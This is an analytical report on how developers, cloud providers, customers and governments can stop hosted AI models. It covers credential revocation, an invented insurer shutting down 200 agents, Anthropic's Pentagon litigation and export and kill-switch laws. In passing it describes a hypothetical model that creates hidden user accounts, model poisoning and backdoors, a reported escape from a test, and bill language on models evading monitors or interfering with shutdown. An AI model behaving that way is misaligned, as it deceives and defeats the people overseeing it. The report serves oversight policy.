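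AWS's temporary credentials also last an hour by default and can last up to 12 hours. A customer can revoke them, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this cuts off only people and programs that signed in before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it. An agent that automatically signs in again a minute later regains access. Revocation also blocks everything else the same sessions were doing on AWS, so someone unconnected to the agent could lose unsaved work.

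Deleted API keys can also keep working for a while. In May 2026, Leon created and deleted a Google key ten times, sending several requests a second after each deletion until they stopped succeeding (*Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, 2026). The keys worked for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. A newer type of Gemini key stopped after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report as an urgent bug on 22 May, so the older keys may now stop sooner. Leon mainly tested keys for Gemini, not Claude, but found the same delay with Google's maps and database services.

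On Bedrock, a customer can deactivate a long-term key and reactivate it later. Short-term keys last at most 12 hours, and AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* recommends blocking them through the login that created them. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, creating a long-term key also creates a user account in the background, and deleting the key doesn't delete that account. AWS recommends long-term keys only for trying out Bedrock, and people often abandon such trials, so they may forget the accounts too.

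| | Bedrock | Google Cloud | Claude in Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to block a model | "Immediately", but AWS warns of delays | Up to 15 minutes | No published time |
| Running batch jobs | Stop each one | Unclear | None |
| Temporary credentials | 1 hour by default, up to 12; the customer can revoke them | 1 hour by default, up to 12; the customer can disable the account | Typically 1 hour |

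None of these controls undoes what an agent has already done in other systems. In the earlier hotel example, the user account the agent added would still exist even if the airline blocked every model on every cloud, and the airline would have to ask the hotel chain to remove it. Blocking models also would not reverse a payment an agent had sent, or stop an ordinary program it had written to run every night without a model.

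### Stopping 200 agents

Suppose an insurer called Hexley uses 200 AI agents to pay small claims. Each runs in its own session and makes a payment about every ten minutes. They use Claude on Bedrock, and if a request fails, Hexley's software sends it to Claude on Google Cloud. An engineer discovers that the agents are paying claims Hexley has already paid.

Hexley and all the times below are invented, except Google's stated maximum of 15 minutes. The engineer works alone but can start one step while waiting for another to take effect. The last two columns show the minutes elapsed when each step is complete, depending on whether the engineer starts with Bedrock or with the payments.

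| Step | Work | Further wait | Complete, Bedrock first | Complete, payments first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the login the agents use to make payments | 3 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Deny Claude on Google Cloud | 3 | 15 | 32 | 21 |
| Turn off the fallback | 4 | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| Deny Claude on both Bedrock endpoints | 3 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Stop 12 batch jobs | 6 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Check both clouds' logs for new answers | 5 | 0 | 37 | 26 |

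The engineer starts with Bedrock because the agents run there. The engineer blocks the model, stops the batch jobs, spends five minutes checking the logs and finds that all 200 agents moved to Google Cloud when the Bedrock block took effect. The engineer then blocks Google Cloud, disables the payments login and turns off the fallback. By the time the login stops working, the agents have made about 400 more payments.

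In the better order, the engineer follows the table from top to bottom. The agents make about 60 more payments, and the last agent loses access to the model after 15 minutes instead of 24. The batch jobs run ten minutes longer, so this order would be wrong if they were causing the damage.

The total falls from 37 minutes to 26 because the engineer starts Google's long wait 11 minutes earlier. Blocking Google Cloud before the payments login would cut the total to 24, but the agents would make another 60 payments. Extra staff wouldn't help much, because even with several engineers working in parallel, Google's wait and the final check would keep the total at 23 minutes.

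Hexley could do better by preparing. If the agents had their own Google service account, the engineer could disable it and immediately cut off their access to Google's service, without waiting for the organisation's rule to spread. Hexley could also write the Bedrock rule in advance and include both endpoints.

After 26 minutes, somebody still has to trace the wrong payments and ask for the money back. The 200 sessions may still be open and retrying their requests. If a colleague lifted the block before closing them, the sessions could resume.

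### What the end user can do

The traveller using the airline's chatbot has none of these controls. Closing the window ends the conversation on the traveller's screen, but an agent that has already started changing a booking may carry on. The traveller can't revoke the airline's keys and probably doesn't know which model is answering or which cloud it runs on.

Some end users have slightly more choice. A programmer using Copilot can pick another model from the menu, but this doesn't change which model colleagues use. If an administrator has removed a model, the programmer can't restore it and can only ask why, as some did on 3 March.

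Otherwise the traveller can complain. A traveller who sees that the chatbot has cancelled the wrong flight may know about the fault before the airline does, but the complaint will probably go to customer service, where few people can change a rule on Bedrock. The complaint could easily take longer to reach an engineer than the engineer needs to stop the model.

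## Can a developer stop its model inside a classified government cloud?

An airline that runs its chatbot on Claude through AWS can shut it off, and so can AWS and often Anthropic. The US military runs Claude on classified networks where Anthropic can't shut it off. Court records describe this arrangement in unusual detail because the Pentagon argued in 2026 that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic sued.

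### How Claude reached classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

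In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* cites a defence official who said AWS was a key reason. AWS supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme, and Claude was the easiest model to deploy on it.

Defence contractors also build Claude into software for the military. One was evidently Palantir, a data-analysis company. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

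A Claude Gov model goes into use in four steps:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or a main contractor.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it, partly with prompts that imitate the work they want it to do. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
3. The Pentagon approves the model, and it goes into operation.
4. If the Pentagon wants a change, Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one, and the testing starts again.

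### What the developer loses

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so Anthropic can't send it a command or a new model from its own offices. Anthropic can't reach the servers behind ordinary Bedrock either. The bigger difference is that on Bedrock, Anthropic can open an ordinary account to send test prompts, and it can ask AWS to remove a model, as it did in June 2026. Inside a classified network, it would need the government's permission even to check on a model.

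Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. Evidence of a problem might therefore exist on a government server without reaching the people who know the model best. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is only a contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

Suppose a classified Pentagon network is running the faulty Claude model from the earlier example, which sometimes creates hidden user accounts. Anthropic could probably reproduce the fault on its own copy, since the weights would be the same. It could then warn the Pentagon, which could switch the model off itself. But Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon had done so, or whether the model had already created hidden accounts. Sending a repaired model would take longer because it would need testing.

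AWS could presumably stop a model on any classified servers it runs. But its customer there is the government, and AWS would take a large risk by cutting off a military system at Anthropic's request alone.

### The quarrel over usage limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from certain government work.

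Hegseth issued the two designations under different laws, and challenges under those laws go to different courts. Anthropic therefore challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the appeals court in Washington, D.C., known as the D.C. Circuit.

The order also showed how quickly the government itself could stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked access immediately. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days.

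Turning Claude off would have taken less than 180 days, but Defense One's sources expected replacing it to be slow. Staff would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacement did what the military expected. Estimates for the replacement ranged from three months to more than a year. A customer in that position can turn the model off itself but has a strong reason not to.

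### What each side meant by control

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility into its models after deployment and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. A developer can influence a model in several very different ways.

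The most obvious way to stop a model is to shut it down remotely. Anthropic had strong evidence that it could not do this. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a sworn statement that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. On 17 March Michael was still warning that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he wrote only about the risks of updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

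The Pentagon's own behaviour also makes the fear of a sudden shutdown hard to believe. According to Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after its relationship with Anthropic had broken down. Claude evidently kept working, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic couldn't shut it off, since Anthropic had promised to avoid disrupting military operations and might not have done so even if it could.

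A developer can also train behaviour into a model before handing it over. Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", and the government's lawyers later called the danger "model poisoning". A poisoned model might work normally for months and then fail when certain words or circumstances arose. Anthropic could in theory do this without any connection to the network, but it would have to plan the failure in advance. A saboteur could find this useful, but it would be nearly useless as an emergency stop because the developer couldn't trigger it in response to a fault discovered later.

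Training can also produce refusals that nobody intends as sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Michael seems to have been worried about something similar when he described a model that works out what a military mission is for and "stops working". A deployed Claude model can't learn between requests, but it could infer a mission's purpose from the text it is given and decline to help. The Pentagon's tests should catch many such refusals, but they could still miss one that appears only in a situation the testers didn't think of.

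Withholding updates is a slower option. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next Claude model, leaving the Pentagon with one that would gradually fall behind its adversaries' models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit made this point to Anthropic's lawyer, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". This gives Anthropic bargaining power but doesn't stop the old model from running.

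Withdrawing staff and support would have a similar effect. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback about its models, so problems would be harder to fix if it stopped. According to Michael, Anthropic also proposed at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its two limits. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. If the officials didn't call, they would be breaking the contract, but the model would still answer.

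| Type of influence | Could it stop a model already running? | How it fared in court |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | No | The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do it |
| Behaviour trained in before delivery | Only in situations covered by the training | The California court saw no reason to suspect sabotage; the D.C. Circuit treated the ability to shape new versions as a risk |
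| Withheld updates | No | The D.C. Circuit stressed that the Pentagon needs new versions |
| Withdrawn staff and support | No | Apparently not central to either decision |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running on national security systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose inner workings people can't easily inspect.

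Anthropic's account is "undisputed" only in the sense that the government did not rebut the sworn statements from Anthropic's executives. Judge Lin relied on those statements and ruled without a trial, and nobody cross-examined Ramasamy in front of her. But the Pentagon ran or supervised these systems, had audited Anthropic's technology for signs of tampering, and had good reason to produce contrary evidence. Because it produced none, Anthropic's account is very likely true, at least for the models then in use.

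The government's fallback argument was about future models. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each one and decides when to install it. The government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Her answer responds well to the claim that the danger was urgent, but it doesn't establish that testing would catch every hidden behaviour. She also noted that many defence software suppliers could try to slip something unwanted into an update.

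The law in this case, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that the designation failed even under maximum deference because there was no articulable reason to expect sabotage. She also ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

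The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude presented a national security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

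The majority doesn't seem to have found that Anthropic had a kill switch. When Anthropic denied having one, the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". By the judges' reasoning, even if Anthropic has no control over the current model, the Pentagon will soon need a new one, and Anthropic will decide how it behaves.

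The two courts applied different laws, so they disagreed less about the facts than their results suggest. The D.C. case was about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which doesn't require an adversary. The majority read it to cover any person who manipulates a product so as to deny the government some function, and wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

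The majority's decision depended largely on how it defined two ordinary words. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests could be manipulating it to deny a function. CCIA thinks this goes much too far. Its members have an obvious interest in the question, but the concern seems reasonable because every developer trains its models to refuse something.

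The majority also gave the Pentagon more deference on national security than Judge Lin had. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. This was a judgement about how far courts should second-guess the military, not evidence of what Anthropic could do to a running model. The court had taken a similar approach months earlier, when it refused to pause the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges in that earlier decision weighed a limited financial harm to one company against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

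### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" next to words like "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive acts that involve deception. She saw nothing deceptive in a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked.

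She also warned that if Anthropic's openly stated limits make it a security risk, its replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or face the same label. That would give the new developer a reason to give up its safeguards before negotiations began.

The dissent makes the stronger case about the law's purpose, but the majority better understands why the Pentagon was uneasy. The military would depend on whoever trains its next model, though that is true of every other AI developer, and the Pentagon could have addressed the concern by simply not buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer made this argument at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

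The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But her ruling couldn't remove the other designation, which stayed in force.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a fairly small basis for a prediction.

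### OpenAI's and Google's positions

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two restrictions closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

OpenAI also described structural protections, which Duffy considers significant. But she finds that if the government breaks the agreement, OpenAI can enforce it only by ending the contract. OpenAI wrote that it could do so but didn't expect to need to.

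Ending a contract would not by itself remove a model from a government server. If the Pentagon ran the model and kept the weights, it might still be able to use them after losing the legal right to do so. OpenAI would then have to go to court, probably without being able to see what the model was doing.

OpenAI would be much better able to stop its model if it ran some of the safeguards itself. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed a reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is weak evidence on its own. Whether the layer gives OpenAI any control depends on who operates it. If OpenAI's staff can update it and see what it flags, they could refuse a request inside the Pentagon's system. If only the Pentagon can, the layer would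 be closer to Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google runs its Gemini models on its own cloud. If the Pentagon used Gemini there, Google would be both developer and operator, and its staff might be able to stop a model without asking another company. But this would help only if the contract let them act, and the government might control the machines in a classified system even in a Google data centre.

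| | Who runs the model | Who controls the safeguards | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Gov | Partners or the Pentagon | Anthropic trains the model; it can't see or operate the monitoring | Complain, withhold future models or end the contract |
| OpenAI's 2026 agreement | Depends on the deployment | Depends on who operates the safety layer | End the contract |
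| Google's Gemini | Google, if the Pentagon uses Google's cloud | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

### Is the developer's off switch a danger or a safeguard?

A military buyer has good reasons not to want a developer's off switch in its systems. An enemy who stole the developer's credentials could use the switch at a critical moment. The developer's staff could also make a mistake, because they wouldn't know what the model was being used for. If they stopped an agent that was helping to route ambulances or aircraft, the sudden loss could be more dangerous than the fault they were worried about.

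Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the broader case for the Pentagon. He objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". His objection applies even if the supplier has no remote switch. A commander who thinks the supplier might object to an operation has to plan for losing its help, even if the current model would keep working.

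But the same features that reassure the buyer would worry someone concerned about AI safety. Anthropic sees how its models fail across many customers and may be the first to learn of a serious fault. On a classified network, it can only warn the Pentagon, which then has to decide whether to give up a tool that it may need months to replace, possibly during a war.

This is a bigger problem if the danger comes from the customer. Suppose officials used Claude for the mass surveillance that the contract forbids. Anthropic probably wouldn't know. If it found out, it would want to stop the model but would have no way to do so, and the Pentagon, which could stop it, would not want to. Duffy argues that Congress should set the limits on military AI instead of leaving them to companies' terms of service. That seems right for surveillance and weapons, since a private company's veto over the military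 would be hard to defend even if its executives had good judgement. Someone with access to the classified system would still need to check whether officials were obeying the law.

The government's objection to off switches also seems to depend on who controls them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) examines the episode. The government relied on Anthropic's ability to cut off its customers within hours, three months after the Pentagon had called a similar ability an unacceptable risk to itself. This wasn't strictly a contradiction, because the two departments were acting under different laws.

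A partial solution would be to leave the power to stop the model with the Pentagon and give the developer better information. Claude Gov already records risk scores, and a few Anthropic employees with security clearances could review them inside the classified network. The Pentagon could also agree to send the company's warnings to a named officer with the authority to stop the model, and to record the reason if that officer chose not to. An enemy couldn't use these arrangements to disable a military system from outside. They would help with a model that creates hidden accounts, because both sides want to find the fault. They would help much less with forbidden surveillance, because the officials running the programme could keep the relevant records from Anthropic's staff.

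## Who is legally obliged or empowered to stop a hosted model?

On a classified network, the government is the customer and can keep a model running as long as it likes. On ordinary clouds it can also act as the regulator, and no contract between Anthropic and AWS can prevent that. But most AI laws apply to the developer or to the business that uses the model, not to the company that runs the servers. As of December 2026, no AI law in the EU or the United States requires AWS to withdraw a dangerous Claude model from Bedrock at Anthropic's request.

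### The European Commission's power over developers

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and another for the AI systems that companies build with them. For models, the text in the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request milder steps to reduce a risk, but only if it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. The article doesn't attach that condition to a withdrawal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available, so the Commission would probably still want an evaluation first.

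If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. For Claude on Bedrock that is Anthropic, even though AWS runs the servers and bills the customer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is the provider, and the same reasoning should apply to a cloud platform. Another company can become the provider of a modified model by retraining it heavily. It can also become the provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU and the other company builds the model into a product it sells there. Neither exception applies to ordinary use of Claude on Bedrock.

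A request about Claude would therefore go to Anthropic, which would have to ask AWS to act on Bedrock. The AI Act gives distributors some duties, but it defines distributors as companies that supply AI systems, so AWS probably has no such duties for a model on its own. Anthropic could be fined, so it has a good reason to secure a right in its contract with AWS to have the model removed.

The choice of measure could determine whether existing customers keep access. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back or disabling it for those who already have it. If the same meanings apply to models, AWS could carry out a withdrawal by closing Claude to new customers, and only a recall would cut off the airline.

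The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties of general-purpose model providers began, so it could not have used it against Fable 5 in June. Article 93, which the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change, sets no deadline for the provider, and the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The procedure seems designed for faults that can wait weeks. Identifying whom a restriction covers would be easier than in June, though, because AWS usually knows which country a customer is in but not the nationality of each end user.

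### Businesses that build or use a high-risk system

The Act's other stopping duties apply to AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The airline's rebooking chatbot isn't high-risk. But suppose the airline also buys a software company's tool that uses Claude on Bedrock to rank job applicants. The software company is the provider of that system, and the airline is the "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

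Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the airline had built the tool itself, it would have both sets of duties.

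Neither duty requires proof, which is sensible because a business that uses a model rarely has proof that the model is faulty. But fulfilling them stops only the ranking tool, so Claude would keep answering AWS's other customers, including other companies that use it to rank applicants. National authorities can order a provider, deployer or distributor to withdraw or recall a system within at most 15 working days, but a company doesn't fall into any of those groups merely by running the servers.

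The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act this year, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whom did the June export order bind?

The US government stopped Fable 5 with export controls, a much older kind of law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Such letters take effect without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. According to Rozenshtein, the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. News Times (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties.

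The letter cited a regulation about exports for military intelligence in certain countries and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Because the letter required a licence instead of banning the models outright, Commerce could later relax the requirement by exempting named organisations. It did so for Mythos 5 in a later letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

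An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it. There is no public evidence that AWS, Google or Microsoft received one. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, were still asking Commerce whether it had sent similar letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

AWS ran Fable 5 on Bedrock, so if answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, AWS might have been the exporter, and nobody had told AWS it needed a licence. Commerce could have argued that Anthropic was still supplying the model, because Anthropic sold Fable 5 to each Bedrock customer under its own terms. US export rules also forbid anyone to forward or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation is about to occur, and AWS knew about the order. If AWS had insisted on keeping the model running, Commerce could have sent it a separate letter that evening.

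Customers may also have faced some legal risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company's internal tools could export the model if they let foreign staff use it indirectly. The law firm advised customers to check whether any supplier was still routing requests to the suspended models through "managed services or secondary platforms". This advice was cautious for a company that had received no letter, but sensible for anyone who used a gateway.

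### Was the order lawful?

Harvard Law Review's essay argues that the order's legal basis was weak. The military-intelligence regulation covers users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the airline's travellers only send text to Claude and get text back, and never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department's rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

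Commerce could respond that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the programmer's original code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

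Rozenshtein thinks the government has a better argument about individual answers. If Claude told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as controlled technology. But the letter restricted two whole models, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block such answers. A control on the weights would fit the law best, but it would hardly have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

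In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. That inference is fair, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, gives the government's argument that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the careful course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't establish that Commerce had the authority to act. The four members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the law's interagency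 and public-notice process for emerging technologies. A Commerce official later told Congress that no interagency review had been necessary.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little reason for a court to decide the case.

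The objections to the order seem stronger than the case for it, at least where it restricted ordinary users. But they made no difference on the night of 12 June, because a company that receives such a letter can either comply and lose some sales or keep serving customers and risk criminal charges. Almost any company would comply.

A Commerce directive would work far less well on an open-weight model. *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* (Patience, 2026) points out that a directive doesn't reach models such as Qwen and DeepSeek when organisations run them on infrastructure they control.

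### California and New York

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train such a model, and to be able to shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models.

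The second duty would have suited Google when it rents chips to Anthropic, but it was poorly suited to Bedrock, because the airline uses far too little computing power to trigger it and AWS runs Claude there itself. The developer's duty covered only models the developer controls, and it's doubtful that Anthropic controls a copy its staff can't reach. So even a bill with duties for both developers and clouds might not have covered the most common way of buying a model through a cloud.

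Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 doesn't require developers to stop a model, nor does it empower the state to order them to.

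New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes publishing safety frameworks as an emerging consensus in frontier AI law. Publication helps the public learn what a developer has promised, but it does not enable Larkfield to reach Brannock's servers.

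In September 2026, after a series of incidents with runaway AI models, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that these include the kind of "kill switch" he had vetoed two years earlier. Under the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the plan from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For a model on Bedrock, the plan's effect will depend largely on whether the state can send its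 shutdown order to the cloud company as well as the developer.

### The bill that comes closest to covering clouds

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The same week, news came out that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and hacked a technology startup. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) linked this news to the calls for a kill switch, but the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, before the news came out.

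The Office of Congressman Lieu describes the bill as applying to "covered developers", but the text is broader. A company is covered if it does all of the following:

- It operates a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a system that includes one.
- It offers the model to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

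AWS would very likely qualify because of Bedrock. Sales of Claude through cloud platforms came to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. AWS might argue, however, that only its fee counts as revenue. Most gateways would probably fall below the revenue limit, and so would the airline.

The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. AWS can already do this for models on Bedrock and would have to keep that ability. Anthropic's position is less clear. It would be covered because it runs Claude elsewhere, and the requirement would apply to any covered technology "of such covered entity". If that includes the copy on Bedrock, Anthropic would have to get AWS to build it a way to stop the model remotely, or persuade the government that a contractual right to AWS's help counts as a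 "technical capability".

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after a "covered incident". This includes a model killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. It also includes some behaviour that has not caused such harm, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, interfering with a shutdown or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The Claude model that creates hidden user accounts would probably qualify as pursuing an unintended goal. It is unclear whether the same fault would justify suspending the airline's access under Anthropic's customer terms.

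But the Secretary probably couldn't have used the bill against Fable 5 in June. Amazon's researchers had tricked the model into revealing information during testing, and the bill excludes structured testing. The bill is also written for models that misbehave on their own, whereas the government was worried about people misusing one.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and usage records, notify customers where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then check this, which would supply the proof of completion that public hosting terms lack. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the stop would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge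 the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

### Other bills in Congress

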